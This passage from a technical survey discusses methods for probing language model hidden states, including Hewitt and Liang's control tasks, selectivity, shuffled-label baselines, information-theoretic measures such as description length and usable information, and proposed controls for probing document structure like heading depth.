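The number of parameters only partly explains a probe's selectivity. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a full linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights. The paper is inconsistent about whether its chosen probe with one hidden layer had ten units or 45, but even with 45 it would have only about 48,000 weights. That probe's selectivity was 16.6, compared with 26.0 for the full linear probe, so nonlinearity seems to make memorising easier even when probes are similar in size.

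Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also helped at some strengths, especially on dependencies. Training on less data worked for parts of speech, presumably because a probe can learn a general rule from fewer examples than it needs to learn thousands of unrelated labels. On dependencies, it lowered accuracy on the real task too much. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech but made the multilayer dependency probes more selective.

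Dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular remedy at the time. It didn't reliably help multilayer probes, and on parts of speech a dropout of 0.4 made them slightly less selective. One likely reason is that researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and memorising word labels creates no such gap because the same labels apply in the test sentences. Dropout did help the bilinear probe, which reached a selectivity of 16.7, compared with 7.9 for the version that Hewitt and Liang chose with weight decay, and was only 0.6 points less accurate.

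### Why accuracy can misrank layers

Researchers often train the same probe on every layer and conclude that the most accurate layer represents the property best. Hewitt and Liang showed how this can go wrong by comparing ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that ran on the same word embeddings, a form of random-weights control. These are the results of the linear part-of-speech probe, with control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

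| Representation | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has 0.6 points higher accuracy than layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. The probe was the same size for both layers, so the lower control accuracy on layer 2 means that words are harder to identify from that layer. Layer 1 may therefore have scored higher on accuracy because its probe could rely more on word identity, not because it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative hypothesis, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

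Layer 2 of the trained network beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points of accuracy, and falls 0.1 points behind it when the probe has a hidden layer. But the untrained network's control score shows that it makes words much easier to identify, so the two similar accuracies may well have different sources. They therefore don't establish that training added almost nothing.

Hewitt and Liang call the advantage of layer 2 consistent across all their probes, but the bilinear dependency probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Even so, a small difference in accuracy between layers can't show which one represents a property better if the layers also differ in how easily a probe can recognise the words. For example, an early layer might do well on section headings because words like "Introduction" are easy to read there. The next section discusses whether selectivity ranks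 layers better than accuracy does.

### Control tasks on transformers

The method carried over to transformers with little change. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used it to check a multilayer part-of-speech probe on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The probe scored 96% on the real task and 63% on the control, for a selectivity of 33 points. That is far above the 4.5 points for the default one-hidden-layer probe on ELMo. The difference doesn't show that RoBERTa's states are better, because Starace and colleagues used 17 tags instead of 45, different training text and a different probe, and each of these can change the control score.

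Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used control tasks to follow what two Pythia language models learned during training. They trained linear probes at 19 points between the first training step and the last. For two of their tasks, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the grammatical tree, selectivity was negative at every point, because both properties depend mostly on the rest of the sentence, while the control labels depend only on the word, which is easy to read from the hidden states. Selectivity on both tasks still rose steadily during training. A negative value therefore shows that an arbitrary label for the word was easier to learn than the real one, not that the property is missing. This is quite likely to happen for any property that depends on context, including an element's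 depth in a document.

A control score also doesn't measure how much word identity helps with the real task. Measuring that requires a baseline that uses only the word. Wang and colleagues built one for the task of predicting whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Their baseline took the last word before the verb and predicted the label that usually went with it in training. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always predicting the more common label. A probe that scored 85% on this task would have shown almost nothing beyond word identity, whatever its selectivity.

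### Labels shuffled for each example

Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among their standards for reporting probing results. They define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This also describes a different and now common procedure, shuffling the real labels among the examples or drawing a new random label for each one. Hewitt and Liang distinguished the two in 2019, when they contrasted their own method with a 2017 study by Zhang and colleagues that randomised labels example by example to show that neural networks can fit pure noise.

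A probe may memorise shuffled labels in its training set, but what it memorises is no use on new examples, whose labels were drawn separately. If *q*ₖ is the share of label *k* among the shuffled labels, the probe's expected accuracy on held-out examples is

Σₖ P(the probe predicts *k*) × *q*ₖ

This score can't exceed the share of the most common label, and with *K* equally common labels it is always 1/*K*. The formula doesn't include the size of the probe or the quality of the hidden states. Subtracting this score from the real accuracy gives roughly the margin over guessing, which is useful but isn't selectivity in the original sense.

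Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, were early to use the term "selectivity" for a comparison with shuffled labels. They trained a probe with 100 hidden units to predict from the names of two countries whether they share a border. Citing Hewitt and Liang, they shuffled the labels for their control and reported selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 for six models. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six, but it had to be near 0.5 for a yes-or-no question with balanced labels, so these accuracies don't show that the probe memorises little. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, also defines selectivity by training on permuted labels.

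The control score barely changes even between very different models. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters to predict a three-way label for the evidence a model has retrieved. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels. The paper takes the difference as evidence that the probe isn't "simply separating arbitrary classes", but a probe that could separate arbitrary classes perfectly in training would have had the same held-out score on shuffled labels.

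Kim and Kim note that their random-label control marks the level of chance and does not measure the probe's capacity. The control stayed between 25.30% and 25.33% at every point they probed in PatchTST, so switching from accuracy to selectivity changed their main result only from 26.71 points to 26.70. Their multilayer probe would also have scored about 25% with random labels, giving it a selectivity of at least 70 points for variance on the first vectors, even though the probe was doing the calculation itself.

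### What shuffled labels can detect

Shuffling is still a useful check on the experiment. A score clearly above the base rate means something is wrong, such as test labels affecting the training or selection of the probe. This may have pushed Kim and Kim's scores slightly above 25%, because they tested each probe 60 times during training and reported the best result. The excess of 0.3 points is harmless here, but it could be much larger with a small test set.

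Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran a more careful version on small models that process sequences step by step. One task labelled each position with the current nesting depth in a string of brackets, from 0 to 10. Another labelled whether the string so far contained an odd number of ones, and a third tracked which of six arrangements a series of moves had produced. Jiang describes the control as following Hewitt and Liang, but it swaps whole series of labels between sequences. The hidden states from one string of brackets might get the depths from another, so that the state at position 7 gets the other string's label for position 7.

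| Task | Baseline from position alone | Range of mean control accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 50.00% | 49.80–50.20% |
| Bracket depth | 24.23% | 24.15–24.32% |
| Six arrangements | 17.71% | 17.47–17.88% |

The real probes reached 100% on bracket depth, at least 99.97% on odd or even, and at least 93.83% on the six arrangements. The bracket baseline is the most informative. With 11 possible depths, guessing evenly would score only 9.1%, but position helps a lot in predicting depth. Every string starts at depth 1, and each bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is always odd at odd positions and even at even ones. Jiang's shuffle preserves these patterns, so its score shows how well a probe can do using position alone. Headings probably need the same caution, because an article's first heading is rarely deeply nested.

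Moving the labels as a block also helps the control reveal a split that puts positions from the same string in both the training and test sets. Jiang avoided this by splitting the sequences before separating them into positions. Otherwise, a probe that recognised a string could have learned its reassigned depths in training and used them to guess the depths of neighbouring positions in the test set, since neighbours differ by only one. The control score would then have risen above 24.23%. Shuffling the labels of all positions independently would have hidden this leak by removing the similarity between neighbours.

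None of this tests the probe's capacity to memorise. With a clean split, a much larger probe would have had the same control scores.

### Recurring types make the difference

Fixing the random labels in advance isn't enough to test memorisation. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gave each question a random answer from A to D, kept it fixed and retrained the probe. According to the paper, a score above chance would reveal the probe's capacity. But it tested its probes by cross-validation, which keeps each test question out of the training set, so the probe could not use a memorised answer. In terms of Hewitt and Liang's ceiling, *s* is zero, which leaves only *c*.

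Wang and colleagues ran into the same limit on their five regression tasks, which predicted statistics such as how likely one token is to follow another. They made sure no token combination appeared in both the training and test sets. The control probes then had a negative R², meaning they did worse than always predicting the average. Subtracting this negative score from the real probe's score gave a selectivity higher than that score alone.

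One response is to do without the control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed for the number of characters in a word, with no words shared between the training and test sets. It argues that control tasks of the original kind don't apply, because memorising words can't help on the test set. That is right about memorisation, but a separate test vocabulary doesn't stop a powerful probe from computing the count itself from information about the letters. The paper limits that risk by using a single linear layer. Paragraphs also rarely recur word for word, so controls for documents need another kind of type to assign random labels to.

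*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used positions in a model's written reasoning, rather than words, as types. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state into another run would recover the answer. Copying recovered the answer more often with states from early in the reasoning. One control gave every position a fixed random label, which a probe could learn and reuse on new questions. Selectivity against this control measures what the probe can decode beyond a state's position. The other control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe could do no better than predict each position's success rate. To beat this control, a probe must tell successful and unsuccessful states apart at the same position.

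## Is selectivity the right measure?

Researchers who use control tasks assume that a good probe extracts a property from the hidden states without learning to compute it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this distinction between extracting and learning, and recommend the most accurate probe available, whatever its selectivity. Other critics still want to account for what the probe learns, but think selectivity measures this poorly. Most of the alternatives they propose are measured in bits rather than accuracy.

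### What the hidden states contain

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the average number of bits by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If *Y* is the label and *R* stands for the hidden states, then

I(*Y*; *R*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *R*)

The entropy H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the hidden states, and H(*Y* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With three equally common heading depths, H(*Y*) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples can't be lower than H(*Y* | *R*), so subtracting that cross-entropy from H(*Y*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe that predicts better gives a tighter bound, so on this view there is no reason to limit the probe's size.

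The definition has an awkward consequence. Let *X* be the text and *R* = *f*(*X*) the hidden states that the model computes from it.

1. Processing can't add information about the label, so I(*Y*; *R*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*).
2. If no two texts produce the same hidden states, some function *f*⁻¹ recovers the text from them. Applying *f*⁻¹ is also processing, so I(*Y*; *X*) ≤ I(*Y*; *R*).
3. Therefore I(*Y*; *R*) = I(*Y*; *X*).

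Suppose the text is Markdown, where hash signs mark the depth of every heading. The text determines the depth, so their mutual information is the full 1.58 bits. The hidden states at any layer that preserves the text must contain the same 1.58 bits, even in a copy of the model with random weights. Without the hash signs, the mutual information would probably be lower, but still the same for the text and all these layers. Mutual information therefore can't show which layer or model represents headings best. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language rather than about BERT.

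They assumed that different texts give different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved this for left-to-right transformers with smooth activation functions, random starting weights and ordinary gradient descent. With probability one, even the last token's final hidden state is different for every text that fits in the context window. A search through about 5 billion pairs of texts found no two with the same last-token state. In principle, the hidden state at the end of a heading therefore identifies everything the model has read so far. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the hidden states have a single correct decoding, but that it is hard to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm reconstructed 20-token texts from GPT-2 perfectly, in 28 seconds on average, but it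 used the hidden states of all the tokens. They left an efficient method for the last state alone to future work.

The usual reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that probing should measure how easy information is to extract. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) compare a document with an encrypted copy. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Pimentel and colleagues partly agree. They accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly.

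Their own experiments support the reply. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 probes of varying size and kept the best. BERT did better in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits behind. With perfect probes BERT could never be behind, because its hidden states also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning to recover that information from limited training data. Their estimates were meant to measure the total information, but they partly measured how hard it was to extract.

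They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is an important part of knowing a language. This objection is less convincing. The language model may well have memorised useful facts about words, but labels that the probe memorises are no evidence of that.

### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different problem when they tried to do without a separate probe. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word or phrase to classify, and had it predict a special token that stood for the label. To steer the model towards the task, they trained a prefix of 20 or 200 artificial token vectors placed before the input. They compared this method with a linear probe and a multilayer probe, testing each on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy on part-of-speech classification and on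 the matching control task.

| Method | Trained model: real task | Trained model: control | Random weights: real task | Random weights: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the trained model, prompting had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the multilayer probe and 40.8 for the linear probe. This suggests that prompting learns the most by itself. The random-weights control suggests the opposite, because prompting barely beat the 12.6% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, while both probes did much better. Results were similar on four other tasks, including labelling names and grammatical phrases, where prompting with random weights never beat constant guessing by more than 0.4 points.

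Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that hidden states can't contain information about random labels. If that were true, control accuracy would depend only on the probe, and randomising the model's weights wouldn't affect it. But randomising the weights lowered control accuracy by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the multilayer probe and 67 for prompting. Control accuracy therefore also depends on the representation, so a difference in selectivity between two models may be unrelated to the property being studied.

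The experiment is weaker evidence that prompting learns little by itself. With trained weights, the prefix learned enough arbitrary labels to score 74.5%. A prefix can act only through the model's own layers, so it may fail on a random model because those layers compute nothing it can use. Randomising a model also doesn't always lower control accuracy, which was higher on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, which kept ELMo's word embeddings, than on ELMo itself.

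The choice of method also affected where information seemed to be. Li and colleagues looked for the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most for each task under prompting. On average, the heads for parts of speech were in later layers than those for any of the other four tasks, but the multilayer probe's layer weights placed parts of speech earliest.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to it, so a confident correct prediction takes few bits and a confident mistake takes many. A fair count must also include the bits needed to convey the trained probe, because the receiver doesn't have it.

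Their online code does this indirectly. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and a training procedure, and divide the examples into blocks that end at positions *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

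*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁)

where *i* runs from 1 to *S* − 1 and *p*ᵢ is the probability according to the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples. Probes that learn quickly have short codes.

In this invented example, a researcher trains a probe on each of two layers, A and B, to tell section headings from subsection headings. After training on all 800 training examples, both probes get 95% of held-out headings right.

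| Examples sent | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.70 | 140 |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.40 | 160 |
| All | | | 300 | | 490 |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 800 bits. The probe on layer A saves 500 of those bits, and the probe on layer B saves only 310 because it needs more examples to find the pattern. Accuracy at the end of training doesn't show this difference. In a real experiment, each block should consist of whole documents, for the same reason that training and test sets should.

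Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Training minimizes the total bits for the weights and the labels, and removes units that take more bits to encode than they save on the labels. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to 55 and 35 units for parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task. The two codes gave similar results.

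Description length separated real labels from random ones even where accuracy did not. On ELMo's word embeddings, the multilayer probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%), but the control labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on these embeddings. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. Description length also showed the benefit of training the language model more clearly. In another set of part-of-speech experiments, randomising the weights above ELMo's embeddings lowered first-layer accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the online code from 192,000 bits to 294,000.

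The main objection to description length is that its ranking of representations depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, measured description length for parts of speech on ELMo. The word embeddings had the shortest code with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838. A simple representation can be quicker to learn from even if a richer one eventually allows better predictions.

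Whitney and colleagues suggest choosing a target loss ε in advance and counting only the loss above it:

surplus = Σₙ max(0, *L*ₙ − ε)

where *L*ₙ is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on *n* examples. Once the probe reaches the target, more data adds nothing to the sum. If it never does, the researcher can report only a lower bound. That happened with the word embeddings, which didn't reach a loss of 0.1 even with all 474,838 examples.

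Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid the need for a target by subtracting the bits that the fully trained model would need for the same number of new labels. In the invented example, if both final probes need 0.25 bits per new label, the excess is 300 − 800 × 0.25 = 100 bits for layer A and 290 for layer B. They developed the measure for fine-tuning, to distinguish abilities that a model already had from those it had to learn. They show that purely random labels give an excess near zero, because nothing learned from them helps with new examples. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks should give a large excess, because a word keeps the same label whenever it recurs.

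### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, keep the form of mutual information but restrict who is doing the predicting. They start with a predictive family *V*, which is a set of functions that turn an input into probabilities for the labels. For a linear probe, *V* contains every function of the form softmax(*Wh* + *b*). The family must also allow the predictor to ignore its input, which a linear probe can do by setting *W* to zero. The uncertainty that remains for the best member of the family is

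H_V(*Y* | *R*) = inf over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*\[*r*](*y*)

where "inf" means the lowest value that functions in *V* can reach or approach. The usable information, or *V*-information, is the reduction in uncertainty:

I_V(*R* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *R*)

An ordinary probing experiment is enough to estimate how much information about a label a probe can extract. If three heading depths are equally common, their entropy is 1.58 bits. If a linear probe then has a held-out cross-entropy of 0.40 bits, the estimate is 1.58 − 0.40 = 1.18 bits.

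If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies again. With a smaller family, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues' example is decryption, which adds no information in the usual sense but makes a message's content much easier to predict. A model's layers could do the same for document structure by turning a pattern spread over many tokens into one that a weighted sum can detect. The definition also covers regression. For linear functions with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, usable information is *R*² times the variance of the label, so papers that report *R*² for a character count already report a version of it.

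The result depends on the choice of *V*, the family of probes, and a larger family may detect a property that a linear probe misses. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. Unlike description length, usable information doesn't reflect how many examples the probe needs, because its definition assumes that training finds the best probe in the family.

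### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often subtract the score of a baseline, such as the word embeddings, from the score of a layer. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can hide what the layer contributes. For example, a layer might encode parts of speech only for ambiguous words like "run". Because most words are unambiguous, the layer would score worse than the embeddings, even though it encodes information they lack.

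Their solution, conditional probing, is to give the baseline *B* to both probes. One probe receives the baseline joined to the hidden state, \[*B*; *h*], and the other receives \[*B*; **0**], with zeros in place of the hidden state. If the score is cross-entropy, the improvement estimates

I_V(*h* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *h*)

On RoBERTa, adding the word embeddings to the probe's input changed the apparent trend for parts of speech in later layers. For a linear probe on the hidden states alone, cross-entropy rose from 0.117 bits at layer 4 to 0.161 at layer 12, as if the model were gradually losing the information. With the embeddings added, it rose only from 0.109 to 0.116, so most of what the later layers had lost was already available from the embeddings. For named entities and sentiment, adding the embeddings did not change the trend across layers.

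Conditional probing also helps decide how to rank ELMo's two contextual layers, which accuracy and selectivity ranked in opposite orders on part-of-speech tagging.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of a linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 points | 31.4 points | 2 |
| Online code (Voita and Titov) | 96,000 bits | 115,000 bits | 1 |
| Surplus above a loss of 0.1 (Whitney and colleagues) | 2,765 | 7,070 | 1 |
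| Usable information beyond the embeddings (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.21 bits | 0.20 bits | 1, narrowly |

The probes and datasets differ, but only selectivity favours layer 2, seemingly because it subtracts control accuracy from real accuracy. Voita and Titov's control labels took 515,000 bits to encode on layer 1 and 717,000 on layer 2, so subtracting the code length for the real labels from that for the control labels would put layer 2 ahead again. Layer 2 gains because words are harder to identify from it, whether or not parts of speech are easier to identify. Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing between probes on one layer than for ranking layers.

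The same method can test what a layer adds to the obvious cues in a document. Suppose the label is the depth of a heading. Let *e* be the average of the heading's token embeddings, *p* its position in the document and *h* its hidden state at layer 10. The researcher trains one linear probe on \[*e*; *p*; *h*] and another on \[*e*; *p*; **0**], and the difference in held-out cross-entropy estimates

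I_V(*h* → *Y* | *e*, *p*) = H_V(*Y* | *e*, *p*) − H_V(*Y* | *e*, *p*, *h*)

A result near zero would mean that a linear probe can learn almost nothing about depth from layer 10 beyond what the heading's words and position provide. A positive result is harder to interpret. If *p* is a single number, a linear probe can't easily learn that the first heading is a special case, so separate indicators for the first heading and for each tenth of the document are better. A linear probe also can't combine words with position, for example to learn that "Methods" means something different near the end of a paper. If the hidden state contains that combination, it will count as something the layer added. The same is true of the order of the words in the heading, which an average of embeddings leaves out.

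### Which measure to report

The measures suit different questions.

| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Selectivity | How much better a probe does on real labels than on arbitrary labels for the same words |
| Mutual information | How far an ideal reader could predict the label, with unlimited computation |
| Description length | How many bits it takes to learn and send the labels of a particular dataset |
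| Usable information | How much a chosen type of probe can reduce uncertainty about the label |
| Conditional usable information | How much a layer reduces that uncertainty beyond a chosen baseline |

Accuracy is still a common measure. Jiang and Kim and Kim both reported it in 2026 alongside a baseline from random or reassigned labels. The alternatives are also in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes description-length probes and cites earlier work in which online codes gave much tighter estimates than variational ones. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares representations by their usable information. Few papers treat the type of probe as a hypothesis, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend. Lee and colleagues found 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December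 2025. They sorted a selection of these by how each used the hypothesis, and by far the largest group assumed it to justify linear tools such as probes.

For most studies of document structure, usable information is the easiest improvement on accuracy. It needs only the label frequencies and the held-out cross-entropy, which the researcher has already computed if the probe is a classifier. The conditional version needs one more probe, trained on the baseline. Voita and Titov's online code needs ten probes, trained on between 0.1% and 50% of the data, so it makes most sense when the researcher wants to know how many examples a probe needs.

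## How can controls be built for documents?

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because the same words occur in the training and test sets. Paragraphs almost never recur, so a probe that memorizes a paragraph's random label can't use it on other documents. A control for documents has to attach its random labels to something that does recur, or change something other than the labels.

### The ceiling on a control score

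Hewitt and Liang's ceiling on control accuracy also applies to documents. Let *r* be the share of test units (headings or paragraphs, say) whose exact text also occurred in training, and let *K* be the number of equally likely labels. The highest control score to expect is then

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*

Suppose there are three depth labels and 60% of the test headings also occurred in training, as "Introduction" and "Methods" surely would. The ceiling is then 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 0.73. Almost no test paragraphs also occur in training, so the ceiling for paragraphs is about 0.33, the same as guessing.

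When no input recurs, selectivity is just the margin over guessing, as it is with labels shuffled for each example. A probe that gets 90% of paragraphs right on a three-label task has a selectivity of about 57 points, even if it only counts hash signs. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the hidden states "genuinely" encode the property, which is how Barez and colleagues interpret it. *Cosine Misleads*, for example, reports selectivities above 25 points at one location in its models and below 10 at another. With four possible answers and no recurring questions, these figures mean only that accuracy was above roughly 50% at the first location and below roughly 35% at the second.

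Differences in *r* also make selectivity hard to compare across collections. If a probe gets 90% of real heading depths right in two collections, its selectivity is at least 17 points in the one where *r* is 0.6 and at least 43 points in the one where *r* is 0.2. The difference may arise only because the second collection has more unusual headings.

New paragraphs still contain words and phrases from the training data. In Wang and colleagues' regression tasks, the real probes could generalise to new combinations of two or three tokens partly because every token in them had appeared in training. Likewise, a probe might learn that paragraphs beginning "In conclusion" come last, and assigning random labels to whole paragraphs would not reveal this.

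### Random labels for heading strings

Headings are the part of a document most like words, so the original method can be adapted to them. The researcher assigns each distinct heading string a random depth, drawn in the same proportions as the real depths, and uses that depth in every document. For example, "Statistical analysis" might always be labelled a top-level heading, whatever its real depth. The documents, the hidden states and the type of probe stay the same. None of the cited studies used this control.

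"2.3 Statistical Analysis" and "Statistical analysis" should count as the same string. The section numbers also have to come out of the text that the model reads, because they reveal each heading's depth. In any collection of research papers, a few strings account for many of the headings. One unlucky draw could give most of those strings the same label and make guessing easy, so it would be safer to average over several draws. Jiang used ten draws for each control probe, across three copies of the model.

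The raw score mixes familiar headings with new ones. If the probe is at chance on the new ones, its accuracy on the familiar ones is

(*A* − (1 − *r*)/*K*)/*r*

where *A* is the overall control accuracy. With *r* = 0.6 and *K* = 3, an overall score of 0.60 means that the probe got 78% of the familiar headings right. It's simpler still to report the two groups separately, for the real task as well as the control. A real score that holds up on new headings can't come from memorising whole strings.

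High selectivity could still come from the wording of part of a heading. A probe might learn that headings beginning "Analysis of" are usually subsections, and apply this to a heading it has never seen. That would raise accuracy on the real task but not on the control task, so selectivity would go up even though the probe had only learned about wording.

A baseline that uses only the text can help to detect this. *Knowing Before Answering* includes one for its three-way labels, a logistic regression on word frequencies. It scored 0.356, barely above chance and far below the probes, so word choice carried almost no information about the labels. Such a baseline would probably do much better on heading depth. However, because it ignores word order, it may miss cues that a language model detects within a single heading.

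The recipe can be adapted to other tasks. For paragraphs, the recurring type could be the first word. With endpoint pooling, the two tokens the probe reads will often be something like "The" and a full stop. Giving each first word a random label would measure how much the probe can memorise about openings, with *r* close to one. For a probe that picks out an element's parent, each heading string could get a fixed rule to always choose the title, the previous heading or the heading itself. These three rules follow Hewitt and Liang's rules for grammatical dependencies. Like the control for heading depth, neither adaptation has been tried.

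### The atomic control

In the atomic control, the language model processes each element by itself, and the researcher trains a new probe on the resulting hidden states. For a task on pairs, the model processes the two elements in separate runs, and the probe receives their joined vectors as usual. The model's weights, the wording and length of each element, and the type of probe all stay the same. Only the rest of the document is missing, so anything the atomic probe predicts correctly can be predicted without that context.

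Buchmann and colleagues designed this control for documents, but the idea also works for single words. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), a study of word meaning in language models, gave its models only the probed word instead of the whole sentence. In one task, accuracy stayed high when the probe read the target word and fell to chance when it read any other word. We would expect this if the other words had carried information about the target only because the model had read them together with the target.

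A lower atomic score shows that something about the document helped the probe, but it doesn't show whether that was position or something else. LED adds an absolute position vector to each token, so in a full document the hidden states may encode that a heading starts near token 9,000. In the atomic control, every element starts at the beginning of the input, so the probe can't compare the positions of two elements, as Buchmann and colleagues note. This alone could explain the gap in scores, even if the model never related a heading to the text around it.

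With LED, a researcher could test this by giving each isolated element its original position numbers. That wouldn't work for LongT5 or the many current models with rotary position encoding, because they use only the distances between tokens, and moving every token by the same amount leaves those distances unchanged. For these models, a researcher could instead surround the element with text from another document, matched in length to the original surrounding text. The input would then also be more like the long documents the model was trained on, whereas a heading on its own may produce unusual hidden states. None of the cited studies has tried either method.

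In a left-to-right model, the first token of an input has no earlier text to draw on, so its hidden state depends only on which token it is. If the researcher uses endpoint pooling, half of each atomic vector therefore contains only the identity of the element's first token. In the full document, the same half could contain information about everything before it, so the pooling might explain some of the gap between the two scores. Using only the last token in both conditions would be fairer.

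### The random-weights control

The random-weights control tests whether training a model's layers made document structure easier for a probe to find. In a copy of the model, the researcher re-initialises all the weights except the embeddings at random, then runs the same documents through it and trains a new probe with the same labels. If the probe on the trained model does no better than the probe on this copy, there is no evidence that training the layers helped.

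The control is demanding because the embeddings retain what the model learned about individual words in training. Buchmann and colleagues point out that a probe can infer an element's type from a word such as "Introduction" or from the number of tokens. In LED, the position embeddings of the first and last tokens together indicate that number. For pairs, the elements' types and shared words hint at how the two are related. The probes on the random copies of both LED and LongT5 put most of their weight on the first layer, so they seem to have relied mainly on such cues.

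Buchmann and colleagues go further, saying that the random layers hold no additional information. Random layers may still make information easier to extract, as in Alain and Bengio's untrained network for handwritten digits, so there is good reason to probe the whole random copy and not just the embeddings. The result also depends on which random weights are drawn, so one copy isn't enough to judge a small difference.

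A probe may do better on the trained model than on its random copy for more than one reason. Li and colleagues found that randomising GPT-2's weights made both real and arbitrary word labels harder to learn. For documents, part of the gap might therefore exist only because headings are easier to recognise in the trained model. Running the heading-string control on both models would help to check this. Training may also improve how the model represents a heading's own words without using the surrounding document, so the random-weights control can't replace the atomic one.

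### Boundaries in random places

A model might respond to any boundary, whether or not it marks a real paragraph. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* tests this with randomly placed boundaries that are as frequent as real ones.

The study trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on Wikipedia articles, web pages and Python code. Each token had three position numbers instead of one: its paragraph's number, its sentence's number within the paragraph, and its own number within the sentence. A control model had the same design, but its paragraph numbers were based on random boundaries. These boundaries changed at every training step, so the control model could not learn that any particular place in a document was a boundary.

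The study's main measurement was of attention and did not use a probe. The study compared the logarithm of the attention between two tokens in the same paragraph with that between two tokens the same distance apart but in different paragraphs, and took the difference. It repeated this for tokens one paragraph apart, two apart and so on, fitted a curve to the results, and reported the curve's lowest point. The percentages below give the approximate loss of attention, converted from these logarithms.

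| Text | Real boundaries | Random boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | −0.772 (54% less attention) | −0.238 (21% less) |
| Wikipedia | −0.481 (38% less) | −0.220 (20% less) |
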